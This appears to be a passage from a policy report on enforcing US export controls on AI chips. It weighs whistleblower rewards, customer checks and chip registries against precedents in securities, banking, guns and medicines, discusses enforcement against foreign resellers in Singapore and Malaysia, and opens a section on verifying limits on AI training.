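The SEC's whistleblower programme had paid informants more than $2.2 billion by September 2024 (SEC, *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024*, 2024). Awards over the next two fiscal years brought the total to about $2.4 billion by 30 September 2026. *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026) gives the totals for fiscal 2023 to 2025, and *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) gives those for fiscal 2026.

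| Fiscal year | Awards | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 68 | $600 million | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | 47 | $255 million | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | 48 | $60 million | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | 65 | $158 million | $2.4 million |

A few very large awards explain much of the variation. One person received $279 million in 2023, almost half of that year's total. By August 2026, three people had received nearly 90 per cent of the $88 million awarded so far that fiscal year, while 14 had received less than $500,000 each. The average by then, including the largest awards, was about $3.3 million, well above the figure for 2025. Wang calls the average a historic low, which is true only if the largest awards are left out.

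Better Markets (2025), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, credits the programme with more than $6 billion in monetary sanctions. The true figure is probably higher. An award cannot exceed 30 per cent of the money collected, so $2.4 billion in awards implies that at least $8 billion was collected, some of it by other agencies. Grunewald used the same reasoning to estimate $7 billion to $22 billion from the earlier awards total. The SEC would have collected part of this money anyway, because some informants only help with an investigation that is already open.

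Most tips to the SEC earn no award. The agency received about 27,000 tips in fiscal 2025, roughly 12,000 of them from two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Awards usually go to tips from earlier years, so they are best compared with older totals. The 65 awards of fiscal 2026 come to one for every 190 tips received in fiscal 2022, or one for every 280 received in fiscal 2023. With a one-in-200 chance of success, the $600,000 award that a reseller's accountant might hope for would have an expected value of $3,000. An accountant with invoices should have a much better chance, because the SEC's total includes many complaints from people with no inside knowledge. The SEC does not publish a success rate for insiders.

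People who go on to claim an award succeed more often. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the SEC (2024) reported that it had issued 305 orders granting awards and 549 denying them between October 2020 and April 2024, a success rate of 36 per cent. Claims are commonly refused because investigators never used the information or because the claimant came forward only after an official had asked. In fiscal 2025 the SEC also reduced eight awards because the informant had waited too long to report, and four because the informant had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Reducing awards for participants would suit chip smuggling, where the people who loaded the crates may be the best witnesses.

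The SEC is slow to pay whistleblowers. After it wins a case worth more than $1 million, it posts a notice and gives informants 90 days to apply. Staff then ask the investigators what each claimant contributed, and lawyers review any proposed award. The claimant can contest the preliminary decision before the commissioners make a final one. An audit by the SEC's inspector general found that the process took more than a year on average, down from nearly four years before late 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Whistleblower Program Improved With More Work Ahead, IG Says* (2022). The process starts only after the case ends, so if the case takes two years, someone who sends a tip in January 2027 would probably not be paid before 2030.

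Lawyers typically take 30 to 40 per cent of a whistleblower's award, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Whistleblower Industrial Complex* (2022). About a quarter of all the money awarded had gone to clients of lawyers who used to work at the SEC. This may be because former staff know how to prepare a useful tip, but a warehouse worker in Kuala Lumpur would have trouble finding a lawyer with equivalent experience of BIS.

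The SEC's experience with sorting tips is more encouraging. In fiscal 2023 the office that reads them processed more than 40,000 tips, complaints and referrals. In April 2024 it had 22 permanent lawyers, supported by about 20 other people. That is roughly seven reports per lawyer each working day, so the staff must reject or pass on most of them quickly. BIS might therefore need fewer than the nine people estimated earlier to sort 1,000 reports a year. Investigating the good ones would take much longer, especially if someone has to visit a warehouse abroad.

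### Whether rewards reduce wrongdoing

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the SEC's whistleblower programme, which covered almost all listed American companies from 2011. Comparing fraud before and after that date would mix the effect of rewards with the effects of the recovery from the financial crisis and Dodd-Frank's many other rules. To avoid this, Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, identified companies whose employees could already earn a reward.

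By 2010, 17 states and the District of Columbia had laws that paid people for reporting fraud against the state, including financial fraud. If a state's pension fund owned shares in a company, false accounts at that company could count as fraud against the state. The federal programme therefore changed less for companies whose shares those funds held than for other companies. Comparing the two groups removes the effect of anything that affected both equally, such as the economic recovery.

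Berger and Lee measured the risk of fraud with the F-score, a formula that uses a company's published accounts to estimate how likely it is that managers have manipulated them. The probability of fraud at the newly exposed companies fell by 12 to 22 per cent relative to those already exposed. Berger and Lee combine the midpoint, 17 per cent, with another team's estimate that 11.2 per cent of large listed companies are committing fraud, and infer that the programme prevented fraud at about 1.9 per cent of large companies. They also found that the earlier state laws had reduced the probability of fraud by 11.5 per cent, with a larger effect where informants stood to earn more.

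This is fairly good evidence that rewards deter fraud, but it depends on the two groups following similar paths without the programme. Companies that attract state pension funds may differ from others in ways that mattered after 2011. The F-score also detects suspicious accounts rather than proven fraud, so managers who got better at hiding manipulation would appear more honest. The study did not compare the programme's benefits with its costs.

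Raleigh (2023), in *The Deterrent Effect of Whistleblowing on Insider Trading*, studied trades by executives and other insiders in their own companies' shares, comparing companies by how much the whistleblower programme had changed the likelihood of whistleblowing. At the more affected companies, insiders' profits on share purchases fell relative to those at other companies, and insiders made fewer sales before bad news. The comparison removes changes common to all companies, but it depends on how Raleigh determined which companies the programme affected most.

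Neither study shows whether money persuades people to report what they would otherwise keep quiet, which is the most important question for a BIS programme. *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) comes closer. It covers lawsuits under the federal False Claims Act. Some appeals courts had issued rulings that raised the rewards informants could expect, while courts in other regions had not. Because the rulings were not a response to local fraud, the regions could be compared roughly as in an experiment. Higher expected rewards led to more lawsuits, and the share that ended in a settlement also rose, which suggests that the extra cases were not mostly frivolous.

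These results apply best to established companies, such as a national distributor or a server maker like Super Micro, which have compliance staff, as well as reputations and money to lose. A reseller set up to make one illegal sale has no lasting business to protect. A reward may still help BIS catch such a reseller, but the studies give little reason to expect it to deter one.

### Requests for untraceable companies

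The best experiment on customer checks tested firms that set up companies for other people. International standards call for these firms to establish who really owns the companies they form. In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman describe how they posed as consultants who wanted to form a company confidentially, and sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries. They recorded whether each firm demanded certified identification, accepted something weaker, asked for nothing, refused or did not reply.

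Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in well-known tax havens, such as the Cayman Islands, followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

The researchers varied the emails at random to test what made firms more careful. Firms were no more likely to follow the international rules when an email mentioned them, and were less likely to when it offered extra money for confidentiality. Firms replied less often to a customer whose background suggested terrorism, but some still offered an untraceable company.

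The experiment has two limitations. The researchers did not complete the purchases, so some firms might have asked for a passport before taking payment. Many firms never replied, and some may have been quietly refusing. The percentages therefore describe the firms willing to do business, the same firms a smuggler would deal with.

A smuggler needs only one careless seller. If 22 per cent of willing firms ask for nothing, a customer who tries ten of them at random has a 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or 92 per cent, chance of finding at least one. To stop a persistent buyer, chip dealers would have to check customers far more reliably than this or warn BIS about the orders they refuse. But fewer firms can supply 2,000 H200s than can supply a company, and NVIDIA can cut off a careless dealer's supply. A dealer who makes millions from one order can also afford a much better check than a firm that forms companies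 for perhaps a thousand dollars each, though the dealer has far more reason to ignore warning signs.

Weak checks on company formation also directly affect chip sales, because the buyer may be one of these untraceable companies. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small American companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Investigators therefore could not look up the owner of a front like the Arizona company in the Treasury's records.

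### What bank checks cost and catch

Banks have had to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions for decades. In *Anti-Money Laundering: The World's Least Effective Policy Experiment?* (2020), Ronald Pol estimated that authorities worldwide recover about $3 billion a year from roughly $3 trillion in criminal proceeds, or 0.1 per cent. Complying with the rules costs banks and other businesses about $300 billion a year, a hundred times as much as the authorities recover.

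Pol's figures probably make the checks look less useful than they are. Nobody can measure criminal proceeds well, and the estimate leaves out benefits other than money recovered, such as criminals whom banks turned away and convictions that relied on bank records. When the US Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report, more than 70 per cent said they had used banks' reports in their investigations. But even if the true benefit were ten times the money recovered, it would be only a tenth of the cost.

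The same report found that compliance costs were about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the three smallest of the 11 banks it examined, and less than 1 per cent at the three largest. Small chip resellers could face a similar disadvantage.

Banks have a strong incentive to report too much, because they risk a penalty for missing a suspicious customer but rarely for reporting an innocent one. Banks and other financial businesses, such as casinos and money-transfer firms, filed about 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in fiscal 2023. Requiring chip dealers to report suspicious customers could cause the same problem on a smaller scale.

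Checking chip sales should cost far less in proportion to their value than bank compliance does, because banks must monitor hundreds of millions of accounts and an enormous number of payments, while large chip orders are few and expensive. If all of NVIDIA's $194 billion of data-centre sales in fiscal 2026 had come in orders averaging $10 million, a $5,000 check on each would have cost $97 million, or 0.05 per cent of sales. If three dealers in a chain each ran the check, the cost might triple but would still be small. It is harder to predict how much the checks would catch, and the banks' experience is discouraging. Criminals with good paperwork regularly open accounts at banks that spend far more on compliance than any chip reseller would.

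### Tracing guns through dealers' records

The United States traces guns without a central register. Each gun has a serial number, and licensed manufacturers, wholesalers and dealers must record whom they sell it to. A 1986 law forbids the federal government from combining these records into a national registry of guns or their owners.

When police recover a gun at a crime scene, they send its details to the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF). ATF asks the manufacturer which wholesaler bought the gun, asks the wholesaler which dealer bought it, and asks the dealer for the first retail buyer's name. Each business must answer within 24 hours. An urgent trace can take about a day, but a routine one commonly takes a week or more.

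ATF's assessment of gun trafficking reported that police submitted about 1.9 million crime guns for tracing between 2017 and 2021, and that ATF identified a buyer for roughly three-quarters of them. Traces fail when police misread the serial number, a criminal has removed it or a dealer's records are missing. Dealers who close must send their records to ATF, which holds more than 900 million such records, mostly as images that staff cannot search by a buyer's name.

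Even a successful gun trace usually tells ATF who first bought the gun, not who had it at the time of the crime, because federal law requires no record when one private owner sells a gun to another. The first buyer may also have been a straw purchaser, who buys a gun for someone else while claiming to be the real buyer. Chip smugglers have allegedly used the same method. A chip register that recorded only first sales would also leave out later resales, when many diversions probably happen.

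Some guns never enter the records because people assemble them from parts without serial numbers. Police recoveries of privately made guns, or "ghost guns", rose from 1,629 in 2017 to 19,273 in 2021. AI chips are much less likely to go unrecorded, because individuals can't make chips like the H200 at home.

The records have nevertheless helped to identify unusual dealers. In 2000 ATF reported that about 1 per cent of dealers accounted for 57 per cent of the crime guns it had traced to active dealers. Some of these dealers just sold a lot of guns, but the figures gave investigators and journalists a short list. In 1999 a dealer near Milwaukee stopped selling cheap, easily concealed handguns because of publicity about it. Webster, Vernick and Bulzacchelli (2006) compared Milwaukee's crime guns before and after the change. Crime guns that the dealer had recently sold fell by 73 per cent, and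 the flow of new guns to criminals in the city fell by 44 per cent. The study covers one dealer in one city, but it suggests that records can change a seller's behaviour even without a prosecution. BIS could use a chip registry in the same way to find resellers with unusually many missing chips, if it adjusted for how many chips each had sold.

### Serial numbers on medicines

The Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013 is the closest American precedent for a chip registry. It requires most packs of prescription medicine to carry a code giving the product, serial number, batch and expiry date. Manufacturers, wholesalers and pharmacies must exchange data when they buy and sell the packs, and must help trace a suspicious one on request. Each business keeps its own records, and there is no central database.

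Congress gave the industry ten years, until November 2023, to reach the last stage, electronic tracing of individual packs. Many businesses were not ready, so the Food and Drug Administration allowed another year and then set later dates for different businesses, ending with small pharmacies in November 2026. The full system has taken 13 years to introduce and has not run long enough to show how many counterfeits it stops.

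A chip registry could begin much sooner. Medicines come from hundreds of manufacturers and reach patients through tens of thousands of pharmacies, whereas Convergence Analysis calculated that two or three chip vendors would cover nearly the whole market at manufacture. Most of the delay with medicines came from connecting many separate businesses' computer systems, which would also be the slow part of recording chip resales. Estimates that a chip registry could be working within a year are plausible for manufacture and first sales but look optimistic for resales.

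A counterfeiting case from 2021 shows how criminals can abuse a tracing system that relies on documents. The drug company Gilead found that its HIV medicines were reaching American pharmacies with forged sales histories. It later said in court that suppliers had sold more than 85,000 such bottles, worth over $250 million. These were often genuine Gilead bottles that criminals had resealed, and some contained the wrong pills. The forged papers listed an authorised distributor as the source, so a pharmacist who checked only the papers would have seen nothing wrong.

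Gilead could disprove the papers by checking them against its own distributors' sales. A chip registrar could also check a reseller's claims against NVIDIA's first-sale data, but this would expose false claims only if someone actually did it. A reused bottle with a real serial number would still pass a check of the number alone. Chips have an advantage here because, unlike a bottle of pills, a chip with a protected secret key can prove its identity.

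### How closely AI chips resemble these goods

The trades differ in the features that most affect whether tracking, customer checks or rewards work:

| Trade | Number of items | Value | Sellers | Who notices a violation? | Can the offender pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Millions | About $40,000 each | A few designers, many resellers | Rarely anyone outside the deal | Large firms can; small resellers often cannot |
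| Shares | Thousands of listed companies | Often millions of dollars a case | Companies and brokers | Investors who lose money | Usually, if the company is large |
| Bank accounts | Hundreds of millions | Varies widely | Thousands of banks | Fraud victims, but few others | Banks can |
| Guns | Hundreds of millions | Often a few hundred dollars | Tens of thousands of dealers | Police who recover a gun | Small dealers often cannot |
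| Medicines | Billions of packs a year | A few dollars to thousands each | Tens of thousands of pharmacies | Some patients and pharmacists | Large firms can; counterfeiters often cannot |

The number and value of AI chips favour a registry. Spending $20 on tracking adds 0.05 per cent to the price of a $40,000 chip, but 4 per cent to the price of a $500 gun. But the chips' high value also attracts more determined criminals. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say the defendants built thousands of replicas to fool an inspector, which a gun trafficker is unlikely to do.

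All three tools are at a disadvantage with chip smuggling because it has no victim to report it. Investors complain when they lose money, and manipulation and fraudulent offerings together made up 55 per cent of the categories in tips to the SEC in fiscal 2025. A patient may notice the wrong pill, and a shooting gives the police a reason to trace a gun. When a dealer sells smuggled chips to a laboratory in Shenzhen, both get what they want, so neither has a reason to complain. BIS should therefore expect far fewer tips than the SEC, and it would need a larger share of them to come from insiders. It also cannot count on recovered chips to start a trace, because most smuggled chips are in China.

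The SEC has received tips from more than 130 countries, according to IAPS's *Issue Brief*, and China was among the top five foreign sources in fiscal 2025. But the tips from China may concern Chinese companies listed in New York, and reporting securities fraud is probably less dangerous for someone in China than reporting how a military laboratory obtained its chips.

Rewards also depend on fines that the government can collect. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026, compared with a median of $29 million a year in American export penalties since 2011. Even the SEC sometimes collects nothing. In one case decided in September 2025, an informant had identified key witnesses and documents and saved investigators a great deal of time, but there was no money to pay the award. A small reseller that spends its profits or moves them abroad would likewise leave a BIS informant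 unpaid. The SEC's record is therefore most relevant to rewards for staff at large server makers and distributors.

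## Can the rules be enforced abroad, and by whom?

Small resellers are hard to fine because they have little money and many are outside the United States. BIS may have a legal right to penalise a dealer in Kuala Lumpur but no way to search its warehouse or take money from its bank account. Enforcement then depends largely on the Malaysian government, or on a larger company further up the supply chain that has American assets.

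### How US law follows a chip abroad

American-made goods stay under US export control wherever they go. Foreign-made goods also come under it if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25 per cent. The foreign direct product rule can cover even an item that contains no American parts.

Each version of that rule has two parts, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2024) explains. The product scope broadly covers goods that a factory makes directly with certain American technology, software or equipment. The other part specifies a destination, an end use or an end user. US law applies to the item only if a sale meets both conditions.

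TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made dies in Taiwan for Huawei, a Chinese customer. The US foreign direct product rule still covered them because TSMC used American equipment and one version of the rule has named Huawei as an end user since 2020. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security created more versions in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It also added 140 organisations in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to the Entity List, according to Holland & Knight.

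### Collecting a fine from a foreign reseller

Suppose a Singaporean reseller with no American staff or assets sends $20 million of servers to Shenzhen. BIS could impose a civil penalty of up to $40 million, and if the reseller ignored the proceedings, BIS would probably win by default. But it would have no assets to seize in the United States, and courts in Singapore and Malaysia, like those in other common-law countries, generally refuse to enforce another state's penalties.

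BIS would have to ask the Singaporean government for help. Grunewald warns that this kind of diplomatic process is slower and less effective than action against an American company, because the foreign government may have other priorities.

Criminal charges can put more pressure on the reseller's owners, who risk arrest whenever they travel. Canada arrested Huawei's finance chief at an airport in 2018 at America's request. But extradition normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and suspects can stay in countries that won't hand them over. Even Singapore has this problem in the Megaspeed case, where it is investigating six people besides Alice Huang, the former chief executive. None of the six has been in the country since the investigation began in February 2025.

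### What BIS can do by itself

BIS can cut a company off from American goods without going through a foreign court. It can issue a temporary denial order without hearing the company first, and the order lasts up to 180 days and can be renewed. It can also add the company to the Entity List, whose licence requirement applies to suppliers anywhere in the world. Wong (2026) reports in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that the Commerce Department moved on 23 November 2026 to list Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. BIS will probably deny licence applications to supply them.

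The listing came 17 months after BIS inspected Megaspeed and about a year after the company's last reported imports. The listing will make it hard for Megaspeed to buy more chips but will not recover those the company already has.

A listing is a serious threat to a company that wants to stay in business. A dealer that earns $10 million a year from American goods would lose $50 million over five years on the list. If BIS lists one smuggler in ten, the expected loss is $5 million, more than the $4 million profit on the $80 million Arizona order. A company set up for that one order loses nothing, because it never planned to buy again, and its owner can register another for perhaps $1,000. In 2024 BIS tried to make this harder by listing several Hong Kong addresses that shell companies shared, but a smuggler can also change address.

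BIS can also put pressure on governments. In its November 2026 rule, it warns that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a worse status under US export law. Malaysia has far more to lose from such measures than a front company has from a listing. The threat is clumsy, though, because restricting imports from Malaysia would hurt American companies that manufacture there.

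### What Singapore prosecutes

Singapore expects companies to take other countries' export controls into account, but does not enforce controls that those countries adopt on their own. It does prosecute companies that lie. Between February 2025 and July 2026, it charged four people and four companies with offences that include fraud by false representation in buying servers, which carries up to 20 years in prison (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd*, 2026). In November, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person over 917 servers (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). The authorities have also seized assets worth 56 million Singapore dollars, or about US$44 million (Chua, *Nvidia chips case*, 2026), which BIS could not have reached without Singapore's help.

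Prosecuting false statements under local law makes customer checks more useful abroad. If an American supplier requires a customer to sign a statement about where the servers are going, a false answer may be a crime in Singapore. Without that statement, Singaporean prosecutors may have no false claim on which to base a case.

Singapore and the United States coordinated poorly in the Megaspeed investigation. Singapore's police began it in February 2025 without a request from any other country. They did not learn until June, when BIS inspected the company with its consent, that the United States was also interested. The servers had passed through Singapore to Malaysia, so the police needed foreign records to find out whether the servers had gone further. They sought information about Super Micro, the American supplier, and asked the US authorities several times to secure its cooperation. Singapore's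 Ministry of Home Affairs says both Super Micro and the US authorities gave limited help.

In February 2026, the police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge Huang over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for providing inaccurate information and barred her from returning. Better records might not have changed that outcome, but they would have settled the question about the servers sooner. With a chip registry, BIS could have given the police a list of identifiers and the address where each chip was supposed to be.

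Cooperation may now improve. Senior Singaporean and American officials discussed the case in Washington in November (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*). Later that month, Singapore's prime minister said the two governments were working on a way to share information so that "America can do its own enforcement" (Wong). Neither government has published the terms, so it is unclear whether American investigators could demand documents from a Singaporean company or would still need its consent.

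### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia, unlike Singapore, controls the chips themselves. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to send American AI chips out of the country. On 15 October 2026, customs officers found 30 AI servers in the free-trade zone at Kuala Lumpur's main airport. The servers were passing through from one Asian country to another and were listed in the shipping papers as electronic components. AsiaOne's *AI chips worth $15.5m seized at Malaysia airport, customs authority says* (2026) reports that officials linked the network behind the shipment to at least five cases, with seizures worth more than 100 million ringgit in total.

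That is about $25 million, less than 1 per cent of the $3.2 billion gap that Juniewicz found in the trade figures for 2024 and 2025. The two figures cover different periods, and smuggling may not explain the whole gap. But the seizures show that a host country's customs officers can stop a shipment that BIS could only investigate later.

The permit rule covers only chips leaving the country. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and data centres there do not have to disclose their end users (Teoh, 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Customs officers therefore have no import permits to compare with the chips still in the country. Malaysia could start its own register by requiring notice of each arriving shipment, a much smaller step than restricting imports.

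In November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister said Megaspeed's local subsidiary was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no foreign authority had made a formal request. Three days later, the ministry said it had not cleared the company. It has since promised to review under Malaysian law whether chips that passed through the country were re-exported, according to *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister* (Alhadjri and Zain, 2026). If Malaysia waits for a formal request before it investigates a company, BIS will have to share its suspicions much earlier than it did with Singapore.

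### Why a host might help

Malaysia wants both American chips and Chinese customers, and US rules increasingly force it to choose. Data-centre projects made up 43.9 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first half of 2026, and the industry estimates that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts investment in the industry since 2021 at nearly $100 billion. Projects that depend on Chinese demand are now at risk, according to Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026).

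Malaysia's government has so far tried to comply with the American rules without turning away Chinese companies. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that it plans to tell all 117 approved data-centre projects to follow the rules once it has the official details. But on 1 December, the prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament that Malaysia would accept export conditions only for American companies that make chips there. It would not stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). His remarks mostly concern chips made in Malaysia, while the November rule concerns chips going into its data centres, but they suggest that Malaysian officials will not screen out Chinese-owned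 buyers on America's behalf.

Singapore depends on its reputation, which gives it a reason to prosecute fraud publicly. Banks and investors use the country because they trust its courts and paperwork, and after the November rule its government called it a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). A government that earned more from the chip trade and less from its reputation would have a weaker reason to prosecute.

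Offers of help might work better than threats. In October 2025, the Republican senator Tom Cotton (2025) asked the US Commerce Department to help Malaysia screen the owners of new data-centre companies. He also suggested faster customs clearance for chips with anti-diversion features. Honest importers would then benefit from tracking, and Malaysian officials would learn who owned the companies they were approving.

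In June 2025, Taiwan added Huawei to its list of restricted buyers under its own law, so Taiwanese companies need their government's permission to supply it. In the Gulf, the United States has relied on licence conditions. In November 2025, Commerce approved sales of up to 35,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips, or their equivalent, to each of two state-backed companies, G42 in Abu Dhabi and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. Both companies will want more chips later, so BIS can punish a violation by refusing the next licence, which is much harder to do with a buyer who wants only one shipment.

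### How much more work BIS could handle

BIS's budget rose to about $235 million in fiscal 2026, and IAPS reports that the bureau planned to use the increase to hire more agents. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees, including roughly 150 criminal investigators and about a dozen export control officers abroad. Grunewald also blamed outdated technology for the bureau's difficulties in mid-2025. The single officer who then covered Southeast Asia and Australasia would make 135 visits a year by visiting three sites a week for 45 weeks. Visiting each of Malaysia's 117 approved projects once would take most of that year, although some are still under construction.

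All three tools would add work. At $40,000 a chip, NVIDIA's data-centre sales in fiscal 2026 equalled nearly five million chips. If each chip needed four registry entries, for its manufacture, first sale, resale and installation, the registrar would receive about 20 million entries a year. Computers could match most of them, but staff would have to resolve the conflicts. If orders averaged $10 million, the same sales would amount to about 19,000 orders. Dealers might report 5 per cent of these as suspicious, or 20 per cent if they feared punishment for reporting too little.

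The table uses these volumes and assumes 1,000 tips a year, one in ten of them credible. All the rates are guesses.

| Task | Yearly volume | Time for each | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolving registry conflicts | 50,000 chips, or 1 per cent | Half an hour | 14 |
| Reading reports of suspicious orders | 1,000 to 4,000 | One day | 5 to 18 |
| Assessing tips within 60 days | 1,000 | Two days | 9 |
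| Investigating credible tips | 100 | Three months | 25 |

The total is 53 to 66 people. At $200,000 each, they would cost $11 million to $13 million a year, or about 5 per cent of BIS's budget. BIS could afford this, though new computer systems would cost extra. Finding investigators would be harder. Twenty-five would be about a sixth of the number BIS had in 2024, and BIS could not set aside the less promising reports, because the Stop Stealing our Chips Act requires a formal investigation of every credible one.

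Most of these people could work in the United States, but someone has to visit the site to check that the servers are there. Foreign companies and their governments can refuse an inspection. Under an October 2022 policy, if a government blocks an inspection for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which restricts the company's trade. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. Together, the two delays would give a smuggler four months to move the chips.

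BIS would also need to explain new duties to dealers, but according to *Mind the Gap* (Powers, 2026), Commerce now emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. Without that outreach, a small reseller in Bangkok may never hear of a new rule, whereas a large distributor can hire lawyers to interpret it.

### The informant abroad

A clerk at a Malaysian reseller might notice that the company is sending AI servers to China labeled as electronic components. The clerk could report this to BIS and qualify for a reward without being a US citizen, but protection from dismissal is much less certain.

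A US appeals court considered the same problem under the law behind the SEC's programme, on which the Act is modelled. In *Liu Meng-Lin v. Siemens AG* (2014), a Taiwanese compliance officer at Siemens's healthcare business in China said the company had dismissed him for warning managers about suspected bribery. The court held that the law's protection against retaliation did not apply, even though Siemens had shares listed in New York, because almost everything had happened abroad and Congress had not clearly extended the protection there. A few weeks later, the SEC awarded more than $30 million to an informant who lived outside the United States. A foreign employee could therefore receive a reward under the programme without being protected against retaliation.

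The Act has the same gap. Its ban on retaliation does not mention workplaces abroad, and the version the U.S. Senate passed provides for serving subpoenas on witnesses only within the United States. The clerk's lawyer could argue that the export law the Act amends plainly covers conduct abroad, but the court in Liu's case rejected a similar argument about other parts of the financial law. Congress could settle the matter with one sentence, but the clerk would still have to collect back pay from a Malaysian company that may have no American assets.

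Malaysia's Whistleblower Protection Act may not help the clerk either. It protects people who report to Malaysian agencies, so a report to BIS alone would probably not qualify. The clerk might be safer also reporting to Malaysian customs, but BIS would then have to show that it had received original information.

Some informants could go to prison for what they disclose. Malaysian law punishes bank employees who reveal customers' affairs without authorisation. China's Data Security Law forbids people in China to give data stored there to foreign law-enforcement agencies without official approval, and a prosecutor might treat documents about a military laboratory as state secrets. The Act bars awards for criminally obtained information only if obtaining it broke American federal or state law, so an engineer in Shenzhen could be entitled to an award and face prosecution for the same disclosure.

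The Act also lets Commerce give foreign police information that could identify an informant. American agencies that receive such information must follow the Act's confidentiality rules, but foreign police need only follow "such assurances of confidentiality as the Secretary determines appropriate". Sharing is sometimes necessary, as Singapore's requests for information show, but a foreign police force's promise may not protect the clerk from a corrupt officer. Commerce should have to get the informant's consent before it passes on a name. Even that may not protect an informant in a small office, where a detailed description of one shipment could reveal who saw it.

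Informants can also lose their reward when BIS cooperates with a host government, because the reward is a share of a fine imposed under US export law. If BIS passed a tip to Singapore and a Singaporean court fined the reseller, the informant would receive nothing unless BIS also collected a fine. Handing over a case might therefore get BIS the best result but leave the informant unpaid. Congress could solve this by allowing a fixed payment when a tip leads to a conviction abroad.

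### Whether pressure on large companies is enough

Grunewald and IAPS reply that BIS does not need to reach every small reseller. Major server makers and distributors are usually headquartered in the United States, and even foreign companies such as TSMC have American assets or customers. Every supply chain for NVIDIA chips starts with NVIDIA. BIS can collect fines from these companies, and it has been raising its penalties, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*.

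Large companies can also impose rules where the host country has none. Malaysian law does not make data centres identify their users, but NVIDIA requires its cloud partners there to provide some customer information and to limit Chinese business to 49 per cent of their services, as Teoh reports. Lenders add more pressure, because data centres with loans to repay have good reason to avoid a US investigation. In the same article, bankers said that about half of the financing deals for new Malaysian data centres had stalled, and one said that no lender would deal with a company once the United States had begun investigating it.

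The reply is weaker when the large company was deceived. If the Malaysian clerk proves that the reseller lied to an American server maker, the evidence suggests that the server maker did not know about the diversion. BIS then has a good case only against the reseller, which cannot pay, so the clerk may earn nothing. A duty to check customers would let BIS fine a server maker that had skipped the checks, but not one that had done them properly.

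Second-hand sales are another gap in enforcement. Once a data centre in Johor sells three-year-old servers to a local dealer, the dealer can resell them without involving any company that has American assets. NVIDIA could refuse to update or repair the servers, but the buyer might not care.

Pressure on large companies also works only if the United States applies it. Singapore's police sought records from Super Micro, a California company well within reach of American law, and say they are still waiting for proper help after more than a year. Congress could require American suppliers to give BIS their sales records for suspected diversions within a fixed time, and let BIS share them with foreign police investigating the same servers.

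## Could these tools verify limits on AI training?

To enforce export controls, BIS mainly has to find out whether chips have reached China. A government that had signed an agreement to limit AI development would have to check that nobody in any country was training a model with more computing power than the agreement allowed. A chip can help break such a limit without leaving its registered address, and a state that wanted to cheat would have far more money than a smuggler and be much better able to hide what it was doing.

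Some people building AI want to prepare for such an agreement. According to the newsletter Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Diplomacy between the US and China has been less ambitious. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the United States made this proposal in September and kept chip export controls out of the talks. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions, but neither side has explained how this will work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

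### Shavit's logs and the directory behind them

Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check what chips have been used for. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Each chip's firmware, the basic software that runs it, would occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory, and developers would keep detailed records of every training run. An inspector would pick chips at random and retrieve their snapshots. The developer would then have to identify the declared run each snapshot came from and prove that the run produced those weights. The scheme excludes consumer devices and aims to keep the developer's models and data confidential.

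Ownership records don't show what the chips were used for. The logs would, but only for chips the inspector knows about. Suppose a developer owns 40,000 chips, declares 8,000 and trains a forbidden model on the other 32,000. The inspector could read every log from the 8,000 declared chips without finding anything wrong.

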